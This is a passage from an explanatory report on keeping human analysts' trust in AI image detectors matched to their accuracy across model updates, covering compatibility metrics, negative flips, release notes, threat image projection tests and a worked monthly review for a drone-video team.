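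The compatible update improved the workers' scores, but the incompatible one left them worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent. After the incompatible update, scores fell, then levelled off as the workers learned the new pattern.

The payments made new errors expensive. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object with the old version and 3.4 cents with the new one, so the update was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single new error cost 16 cents. With a milder penalty, the incompatible update might well have helped. An analyst whose reports can lead to a strike stands to lose far more from an error, relative to the gain from a correct answer, than the workers did.

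The workers also found out after every object whether they had chosen correctly, which let them learn the new pattern. An analyst who rarely gets such feedback could keep the old habits for months.

### Scoring and penalising new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

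In the vehicle example, *C* is 85/90, or about 94 per cent. (It nearly equals the new version's accuracy only by coincidence.) A score of 100 per cent means the update introduced no new errors.

Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The larger training set made every model better at ranking cases by risk, but compatibility ranged from only 40 to 76 per cent. The model with the lowest figure may not have been right more often than its predecessor, because a model can rank cases better and still give fewer right answers at a particular threshold. A new model that fails on 60 per cent of its predecessor's correct answers can be right more often overall only if the predecessor was right less than 62.5 per cent of the time. A model trained on 200 examples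 also probably got some of its answers right by luck, so an organisation replacing a mature detector might see fewer new errors.

To reduce them, the researchers added a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. Let *L* be the usual loss on one example. The new loss is

$$L_c = L + \lambda D, \qquad D = \begin{cases} L & \text{if the old version was right} \\ 0 & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

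When *λ* is 2, an error on an example that the old version got right counts three times as much as the same error on any other example. A higher *λ* increases compatibility. Accuracy falls only slightly at first, but it can fall a good deal as compatibility increases further. Another version of the penalty trains the new model to match all the old model's outputs, but the new model then tends to reproduce the old mistakes.

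The score counts every new error, including those on images that the analyst would check anyway. If two of the five new errors were on vehicles under trees, only three would get through. Developers could therefore concentrate on the cases that a particular user trusts. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some. A team that mostly watches infrared video at night might benefit from its own version, but two teams discussing the same vehicle could then see different boxes.

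### Fewer flips in image classifiers

Researchers who work on image models call it a negative flip when the old model gets an image right and the updated model gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all images that flip this way, which is 5 per cent in the vehicle example.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured flips on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In one comparison, an ordinary update cut the error rate on the original classes from 25.6 to 22.3 per cent. But the updated model got 6.1 per cent of the images wrong that the old model had got right, so it must have corrected about 9.4 per cent. The update therefore changed the outcome for more than fifteen images in every hundred, while the error rates show only the net improvement of about three.

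Flips are particularly likely when developers add classes. If the old model only narrowly labelled a picture as a T-72 tank, the new model may label it a T-90 once that class exists. To reduce these flips, Ricci and colleagues add a constant to the new classes' scores during training and remove it before the model is used. The constant makes the new classes easier to get right, so the model has to learn clearer differences for the old ones. On its own, this would leave the new classes poorly learned, so they also use distillation, which means training the model to reproduce another model's outputs. Their model learns from both the old version, where it was right, and a new model trained in the ordinary way.

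In one comparison, an ordinary update introduced new errors on 9.2 per cent of images, and this method cut that to 6.1 per cent with almost no change in overall error. A variant reached 6.0 per cent but raised overall error from 32.9 to 34.1 per cent. Other researchers average the outputs of several models, which removes some of the new errors caused by chance in training but takes more computation.

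Some updates let a model decline to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the negative flip rate to limit how many previously correct answers such a model gives up. A flip from "truck" to "unsure" would probably do an analyst less harm than a flip to "bus", because "unsure" prompts the analyst to look at the picture.

These methods reduce new errors but don't eliminate them. At a flip rate of 6 per cent, an analyst who went through 500 images a day would still see about 30 that the new version got wrong and the old one had got right. The flip rate also gives every error equal weight, although missing a missile launcher matters more than confusing two kinds of lorry. The results come from test photographs, not from people using both versions, so it is only a reasonable guess that fewer flips would keep an analyst's trust better matched to the model.

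### Trust that comes back by itself

Some people regain trust without seeing a new version. In a second study published in 2022, Dorton and Harper found that lost trust often returned with time, merely because users assumed the AI had improved. They called this "self-repairing and/or buoyant trust". MITRE quotes one user who had no evidence that it had improved: "I would have assumed the [AI developers] had done their due diligence."

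Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, give a total of 29 for all the earlier interview material, so both 2022 studies probably drew on the same people and are not fully independent. The interviews also relied on memory, and interviewees may not know exactly when or why their trust returned.

The user in the quotation assumed that somebody had updated the tool and that the update had fixed the old fault. Either assumption can be wrong, especially where an approval process has frozen the model. Suppose an analyst gives up on a detector whose marks are right 60 per cent of the time, then returns a year later and treats it as if 80 per cent were right. If nobody has retrained the detector and the enemy has changed its camouflage, perhaps only 45 per cent of its marks are now right. The analyst trusts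 the detector more than before without having looked at any new detections, even though it has got worse.

Renewed trust can still be useful if it leads analysts to try the tool again. An analyst who permanently stopped trusting a detector would never find out that a later version worked. Renewed trust is dangerous when analysts depend on the tool again without first spending time checking it.

### Resetting trust after an update

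Drone pilots told MITRE's researchers that they would do the opposite. One had flown with the same software many times but said, "If we [updated] the software, I'd want to reset my [trust level]." That software flew the aircraft rather than analysing its video. Only three of the eight people Dorton and Stanley interviewed for the project worked in aviation, and no one had observed the pilots doing what they described.

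MITRE also has evidence that trust doesn't always repair itself. One drone operator said that when nobody knows which part of an AI system failed, trust doesn't come back even if the system is working again. The type of failure may explain why trust recovers in some cases and not others. In one case, a faulty configuration caused the flight software to lose its failsafe setting, and the aircraft went into a spiral. That failure was obvious, but an image model can start missing vehicles without anything unusual appearing on the screen. Analysts may therefore need to reset their trust after an update more than pilots do, even though they have fewer reminders to do so.

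A reset can help because experience with the old version can skew an analyst's estimate of the new one's accuracy. Suppose an analyst has checked 200 marks from the old version and found 180 right, or 90 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the new version's marks are right. After checking 20 new marks and finding 12 right, an analyst who pools all this experience has seen 192 correct marks out of 220 and still estimates the tool's accuracy at 87 per cent. That estimate would fall to 75 per cent only after about 200 marks from the new version.

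An analyst who starts again from zero gets 60 per cent from the same 20 marks, which happens to be correct. But 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true figure from about 36 to 81 per cent, so a full reset replaces a misleading estimate with a very uncertain one. It also discards useful knowledge if the new version behaves much like the old. A compromise is to count each old mark as a tenth of a new one, which gives 30 correct out of 40, or 75 per cent. The right discount depends on how compatible the versions are, which the analyst can't know without help from whoever tested them.

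### Real improvements, announced ones and changes nobody mentions

An update can affect trust because the tool works better, because somebody says it has been updated, or because it starts to behave differently without warning. Recent experiments are relevant to each of these, but none appears to have tested imagery analysts. The closest experiment tested crowd workers looking at photographs of people.

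Of these studies, the most relevant to real improvements is *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). In it, 153 crowd workers reviewed 90 images, in three rounds of 30, on which software had supposedly marked the faces. Depending on the worker, the software's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80, or fell from 90 to 80 to 70, so every worker saw 18 errors in total.

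The direction of change had no significant effect on how much the workers trusted the system at the end. They may have judged it by the total number of errors, which was the same for everyone. That total is a fair measure of past performance but a poor predictor of accuracy on the next image, since one system finished at 90 per cent and another at 70. However, the session was short, and the researchers asked about trust only once. Some experiments described earlier, with larger changes in reliability, did find that trust changed.

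Announcing an update also seems to have little effect on trust by itself. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, repeated the face task with 107 crowd workers and a constant accuracy of 80 per cent. They told some workers that the system would use their feedback to update between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable, but the system never updated. The announcement had no significant effect on trust or on how accurate the workers thought the system was.

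This result has several limitations. The researchers promised workers that the system would be updated, but not that it would improve. The workers were only partly convinced, giving an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly. Two of the four groups also came from the 2020 experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign everyone at the same time. Analysts might find a notice from their own agency that a new model has passed its tests much more convincing.

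People also perceived changes that had not happened. The workers judged the face detector less accurate in the last round than in the first. In later experiments by the same researchers, people reviewing software that sorted textbook passages by subject thought it had improved, although its accuracy was also constant. The researchers suggest that the impressions differed because wrongly marked faces are obvious errors, while the choice of which words best show a passage's subject is partly a matter of opinion. An analyst's impression that the latest version is better or worse is therefore weak evidence that it is, even when the analyst has used it for some time.

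People also sometimes accept an update that makes a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 online participants correct a software agent that collected coloured balls in a simple game. After each round, the researchers offered most of them an updated agent and warned that it might be better or worse. Some participants saw both versions play the board they had just corrected. When the update had made the agent worse across a wider set of boards, this group chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for participants who saw a board on which the versions' scores differed most.

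Participants in this game had some reason to assume that an update helped. Among those who received every update automatically, 65 per cent of updates improved the agent across the wider set of boards. But people could infer little about the other boards from seeing the agent do better on the corrected one. Similarly, a developer might show an analyst that the new detector now finds a truck the analyst had complained about. The demonstration would be honest and might persuade the analyst, but it would not reveal any of the five new errors among the shadows. The most revealing comparison was also easier to find in the game than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers knew the true score on every board.

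The best evidence on sudden changes comes from chess. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose moves with an AI's advice. For some of them, the quality of the advice dropped from 80 to 20 per cent after 20 of the 30 trials. These players' share of good moves fell from 70 per cent just before the drop to 21 per cent in the next five trials, then recovered to 33 per cent in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not worsen to a similar degree, so the advice was misleading them. Of the 48 players in this group whose starting scores were high enough to compare, only about four got back to 90 per cent of their starting score.

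Liu doesn't say whether anyone told the players about the drop, so the study may not have tested an unannounced change. The drop was also far larger than most software updates would cause, so it should have been easier to notice. If the share of a detector's marks that were right fell from 90 to 85 per cent, an analyst would need to find out whether each of about 250 marks was right to have a good chance of telling the fall from bad luck. An analyst who didn't know that the model had changed would have no particular reason to keep track of this.

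## Which feedback practices keep trust in line with performance?

Analysts can adapt to a new model, or notice that the current one is becoming outdated, only if they get the right information. Developers need analysts to report the errors they see. Analysts need to find out later whether the marks they accepted or dismissed were right. Everyone who uses the output, including commanders who never watch the video, needs to know when the model has changed. The field evidence for several of the practices below comes from a handful of the 30 incidents Dorton collected, so the argument for them depends largely on reasoning about how they work.

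### Getting corrections to the developers

Feedback starts before the model exists, when people label the images that will train it. The participant in Dorton's study who distrusted a tool because of its poor labelling said, "They should have made teams with senior people." It also matters whether annotators can answer "don't know". Suppose they must label the tanks in 1,000 blurred pictures as T-72s or T-90s, and 200 of the pictures are too poor to tell. If they guess, about 100 labels will be wrong. If testers then use those labels as ground truth, a model that was always right would score only about 90 per cent.

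Annotators who can say "don't know" can pass the 200 pictures to somebody more experienced or leave them out. But analysts most want help with hard pictures, and leaving those out makes the model look better than it is, so testers should report how many they excluded. Senior analysts' time is scarce, so two junior people can label every picture and a senior analyst can settle their disagreements, though this won't catch mistakes that both juniors make.

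Once the tool is in use, analysts need somewhere to report its errors and need to see a reply. Replies are useful when developers explain that they have reproduced the fault, fixed it in a particular version, or decided not to fix it and why. One of Dorton's participants had no such way to report errors and could only talk to colleagues, who "basically just commiserated". A form that nobody answers may be worse than none, since Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it. MITRE therefore asks whether anyone has secured the money to act on reports.

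Reports are a biased sample, however, because they leave out misses that nobody noticed. Developers who retrain only on reports may make a model less annoying without reducing how much it misses.

On-site technical support is faster than submitting a form. The evidence for on-site support is one incident in Dorton's collection and the example of a specialist who worked among Maven's first users. An engineer in the room can see that an analyst has misunderstood a setting, whereas a written report might describe the problem as a software fault. However, quick local fixes can leave one site with a version that nobody has tested elsewhere, and the site may lose the engineer's knowledge when the engineer leaves.

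When an event is missed, the team also needs to know whether the software failed to detect it or a person dismissed the detection. One user who spoke to MITRE's researchers lost trust in a tool because nobody could tell which had happened. A log can show this if it keeps low-scoring detections as well as those displayed on screen.

| What the log shows | What might help |
|---|---|
| No detection at any score | New training images or another sensor |
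| A detection below the threshold | A lower threshold or a better model |
| A mark that nobody opened | Fewer marks or more staff |
| A mark that an analyst dismissed | A second look at the image and the analyst's reason |

The alarms that officers in Cannes left untouched would fall in the third row. If one of them had been real and there had been no log, people would probably have blamed the software. But if managers use the log to punish people, analysts are safest accepting every mark.

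### Does correcting a model lower trust in it?

Asking people to correct software can lower their trust in it. In the face-marking experiment described in the previous section, Honeycutt and colleagues asked about half of the crowd workers to correct the software by deleting wrong boxes and drawing boxes around missed faces. The rest only said whether each image was marked correctly. Those who made corrections trusted the software less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. They were still about as good as the others at telling whether it was improving.

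The researchers suspect that corrections made the errors more memorable. Drawing a box around a missed face takes longer than agreeing that an image is right. The workers may also have resented the effort. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Also, every worker had to give feedback, whereas analysts usually choose when to complain.

Lower trust would be an improvement if people had trusted the software too much before. The researchers tested whether the two groups' estimates of accuracy differed, but not which group's estimates were closer to the true accuracy. The trust ratings can't show which group was closer either, because there is no correct score out of seven for software that is right 80 per cent of the time.

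*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) examines which images people should label when they help train a model. In active learning, people label the images the model is least certain about, because those labels usually improve it most. The researchers had 605 crowd workers check a simulated classifier's labels on 25 pictures of dogs, supposedly to train it, and then judge its labels on 25 more. In the first round, some workers saw only low-confidence pictures, some saw only high-confidence ones, and others saw a mixture.

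| Pictures used in training | Labels changed afterwards | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 22% | 3.98 |
| Random mixture | 17% | 4.50 |
| High confidence only | 11% | 4.87 |

The classifier didn't learn from anyone, so these differences came from what the workers had seen in training. Iuzzolino and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but their data can be used for a rough check. The classifier's average accuracy should have been 71 to 82 per cent, depending on the breeds, so about 18 to 29 per cent of its labels would have been wrong. By that count, the least trusting group changed about the right number of labels and the most trusting group changed too few. The workers may not have changed the labels that were wrong, though, so this is only weak evidence that the lower trust was better calibrated.

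Neither experiment studied analysts, lasted long or let people's corrections improve a real model. An analyst who saw a reported fault disappear might react differently. People may also use a tool more even if they trust it less. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it slightly.

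Teams can keep asking analysts for corrections, but the experiments are a reason to choose the images carefully. A detector might be right 90 per cent of the time overall but only half the time on marks that score near 0.5. An analyst who checked only those marks would badly underestimate it. Adding randomly chosen marks would give a fairer impression, and the team could also use those random marks to estimate precision. The drawback is that the model learns less from easy images.

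### Telling analysts what was really there

Analysts can learn from later evidence, such as a sharper satellite picture or a report from another unit, if somebody links it to the original mark and sends it to them. In four of Dorton's incidents, such evidence confirmed or disputed the mark. But organisations tend to follow up only the marks that analysts accepted.

Suppose analysts accept 70 of a tool's 100 marks and dismiss 30. They follow up only the accepted marks, find that 63 were right, and conclude that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time. If 15 of the dismissed marks were also right, the tool's precision is 78 per cent, and the analysts never learn that half of their dismissals were wrong. Following up a random sample of dismissed marks would reveal both errors. The source used for follow-up also needs to be independent of the tool. If another unit reported a launcher because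 it had seen the same detector's output, its report would not be evidence that the detector was right.

Analysts get immediate feedback when they can compare the tool's mark with the raw image under it. But checking every mark can take as much time as the tool saves. One team in MITRE's examples had lost trust in its software and checked every line of input data before running the software, which added a lot of work. It is better to keep the raw image one click away and require a check only for doubtful or consequential marks.

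When a detector reports nothing, its users need another way to check that it is working. Some of MITRE's users went beyond a status indicator and changed an input value to see whether the output changed as it should. This became a routine question in their briefings. A drone-video team could run a stored clip of a truck through the detector at the start of each shift. That would reveal a broken connection or a wrong setting, but not whether the detector can find trucks in that day's conditions, such as snow.

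### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports test security screeners on the job by showing them fake threats. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the fake removed; otherwise, staff search the bag. Screeners also get a message when they miss a fake.

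Threat image projection gives screeners feedback on a job where real bombs almost never appear. The fake threats also make targets less rare, which should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 professional screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9 per cent of bags contained a fake threat.

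They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. If a score has reliability *r*, a score from *k* times as many tests should have reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The airport's data fitted this formula well. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Reaching 0.9, a much better basis for decisions about somebody's job, would take about 386 tests according to the formula. With ten tests per person, reliability would be only 0.19, so about four-fifths of the variation in scores would be due to chance. Ten tests a month would therefore be too few for a manager to rank analysts reliably each month.

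The scores predicted performance on real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, the airport sent people through security with hidden weapons, and screeners caught 79 per cent. A screener one standard deviation better at finding the fakes had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. But screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real objects, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean a screener would find 90 per cent of real threats.

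Scores rose over the four years. Because most screeners were by then near the top of the scale, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 went from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become better at the job or just recognised the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The score also did not count false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have got full marks.

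Some of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images to test screeners are too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images and judged that 34 per cent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those in bags. Screeners who learn to spot badly inserted images may score well without getting better at finding weapons.

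It also matters how closely test targets resemble real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and added extra trials containing known targets. In one experiment with 81 students, the detection rate rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials. It rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent for a letter that seldom appeared in them, which could have been chance. Becker and colleagues found that the extra trials drew the students' eyes towards shapes like the targets in them. By analogy, testing analysts mostly on tanks may make them better at finding tanks but no better at finding launchers.

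Organisations can also collect the results and fail to use them. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that airports' test data were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. Some software was incompatible, and airports could not upload results automatically. The national agency had not looked for nationwide trends in the results it did receive.

### Can the same tests work on video?

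In *Threat image projection in CCTV* (2007), UK Home Office scientists Neil, Thomas and Baker proposed adding threat images to live camera feeds at random, so that managers could measure operators' performance on an ordinary shift. People who know they are taking part in a test are likely to concentrate harder.

*CCTV*, an article in *Security Journal*, reports an experiment with less encouraging results. Seventy-three people watched 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant, and some of them saw graphic objects inserted into it. Those who did showed signs of better alertness, but no statistically significant benefit. Convincing fakes are harder to make for video than for still pictures of bags, because a fake person has to walk, cast a shadow and pass behind things realistically.

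Airport tests also measure the screener, whereas a team that uses a detector needs to know how the analyst treats the detector's marks. The team could run two kinds of test on recorded footage. In one, the software would leave a known vehicle unmarked, which would show whether analysts still search for themselves and find it. In the other, it would draw a box around a rock, which would show whether they reject the mark or accept it without looking.

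A fake vehicle in a live feed could send a patrol to an empty field or even contribute to a strike. Recorded footage avoids these risks, although analysts will probably know it isn't live. Buser and colleagues describe a subtler risk for airport screeners. If fakes are the only threats screeners ever see, they may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no fake.

### Telling people that the model has changed

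A release note is useful to an analyst if it describes the change in terms of the analyst's work. "Finds more vehicles under trees, misses more in the shadow of buildings, not tested in snow" helps an analyst decide what to check, while "Mean average precision up two points" does not. Analysts need the note before their first shift with the new version, and the version number should stay on the screen.

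The evidence for release notes is mostly indirect. The drone pilots who said they would reset their trust after an update could do so only if they knew about it. MITRE also cites Tesla drivers who lost trust when their cars began to brake unexpectedly after an update that stopped them using radar. Release notes don't help when they come so often that nobody reads them, or when developers don't know what an update has made worse.

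To find out, a team can run the old and new versions on the same footage. Suppose both examine 400 vehicles and disagree on 28. Only the old version is right on *b* = 8 of these, and only the new one on *c* = 20, so the new version gains 12 vehicles, or three percentage points. A simple test of whether this is chance is

$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{28}} \approx 2.3$$

A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the team had instead tested each version on a different set of 400 vehicles and got 85 and 88 per cent, the equivalent value would have been 1.2, and the team would have needed over three times as many vehicles to be equally sure. Using the same vehicles for both versions also means that analysts have to check only the 28 disagreements, and the team can list the eight new errors in the release note.

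The new version should run in the background during the trial so that analysts don't see two sets of boxes. This takes extra computing power, and comparing the two versions doesn't reveal vehicles that both miss.

A local acceptance test shows whether the new version is good enough for the team's own sensors, terrain and targets, which an accreditation of a company's development and test procedures can't show. MITRE gives the example of a gun detector that could not tell firearms from school supplies when it was installed in a school. The team should set its pass marks before seeing any results, keep the test images away from the developers, who might otherwise train on them, and replace some of the images regularly.

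A small test can make a detector seem more reliable than it is. If a detector finds all *n* launchers in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its long-run miss rate is about 3/*n*. A detector that finds all 30 launchers in a test might therefore still miss one in ten in the long run.

People who only read the team's reports need less detail, but each report that relies on a detection should record the model version. If somebody later discovers that version six confused fuel lorries with launchers, the team can find every report that might be wrong and warn its readers.

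### Keeping the ability to spot errors

These feedback practices depend on analysts being able to recognise mistakes. If they lose that skill, they will notice fewer errors, and their trust may rise even though the software has not improved. Military users told MITRE they worried about handing over more and more tasks, because they would still need to know how to do the work when something went wrong.

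The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from medicine, where doctors use software to mark growths in live video of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after the software was introduced. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

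That is a large drop for so short a time, but the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season between the two periods may have contributed to it. Analysts also watch video marked by software, so the result is a reasonable warning for them, but not an estimate of how much skill they would lose.

As a precaution, analysts can search some footage with the software's marks hidden and then compare their findings with the software's. This keeps them in practice and provides the two independent searches needed to estimate recall. An hour a month may not be enough to maintain the skill. Someone also has to choose the footage carefully, because searching footage of an empty road won't help much.

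### MITRE's 53 questions

Teams can use MITRE's 53-question checklist to find the gaps in these arrangements. Most questions come with an example from an interview or a published incident. Developers, engineers and users answer them together, and in the response column they record how they will know they have dealt with each problem, and by when. MITRE wants teams to keep revising their answers and not to mark a question "not applicable" just because its example comes from another field.

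A team with a detector already in service can usefully start by asking how users will learn about updates, what they will use to confirm an output, and whether others will know why someone rejected it. The benefit comes from having analysts and developers answer together, since each group may assume the other is keeping a record. However, the checklist doesn't set pass marks, and a team could answer all 53 questions without measuring anything.

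### A monthly review for one drone-video team

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a team of twelve analysts uses a vehicle detector on daylight and infrared video. Last month they accepted 3,400 of its 4,000 marks and dismissed the other 600.

A senior analyst from another team checks 200 of the accepted marks and 100 of the dismissed ones, chosen at random, without seeing the original decisions. Of the accepted marks, 90 per cent are right, and so are 30 per cent of the dismissed ones. The detector's precision is therefore about

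$$\frac{3{,}400 \times 0.9 + 600 \times 0.3}{4{,}000} = 81\%$$

The analysts accepted marks too readily. They accepted about 340 of the 760 wrong ones, or 45 per cent, but dismissed only 180 of the 3,240 right ones.

Each analyst also spends an hour searching recorded footage without the software's marks. Together they find 150 vehicles, of which the software had found 120. Before anyone sees the results, the team leader asks the analysts how many marks in 100 they think are right by day and how many by night, so that their trust can be compared with the software's performance on the same scale.

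| | Daylight | Infrared, at night |
|---|---|---|
| Marks shown | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Marks that were right | 88% | 60% |
| Analysts' average estimate | 90% | 85% |
| Vehicles found by the analysts that the software also found | 96 of 110 (87%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The analysts judge the detector's precision well by day but trust it far too much at night, when they overestimate its precision by 25 points. The night figures come from small samples and could be wrong by ten points or more, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

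The known-answer tests support this. Each analyst had ten during the month, for a team total of 120. The analysts found 48 of 60 unmarked vehicles but accepted 27 of 60 false marks (45 per cent). The leader discusses the team's totals but doesn't rank anybody, because ten tests each are too few to compare individuals.

The team then looks at a convoy that everyone missed one night. They find in the log that the software had detected it with a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.5, so it wasn't marked on screen and no analyst had dismissed it. Someone suggests lowering the threshold at night. That would have caught the convoy but also added false marks to a screen where two in five marks are already wrong. The leader keeps the threshold, asks analysts to search night footage themselves before turning on the marks, and sends the developers 200 labelled night images, with "don't know" allowed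 as a label.

The developers reply with a date for a retrained version, which the team will run in the background for two weeks before deciding whether to adopt it. Meanwhile, the team sends everyone who receives its reports a note that the current version often misses vehicles at night. The checks, searches and tests took about 19 hours, roughly 1 per cent of the team's working time. At the next review, the leader will check whether the analysts' estimates of night precision are closer to 60 per cent and whether they reject more false marks. If they also begin to dismiss many more correct marks, the warning will have lowered their trust too much.
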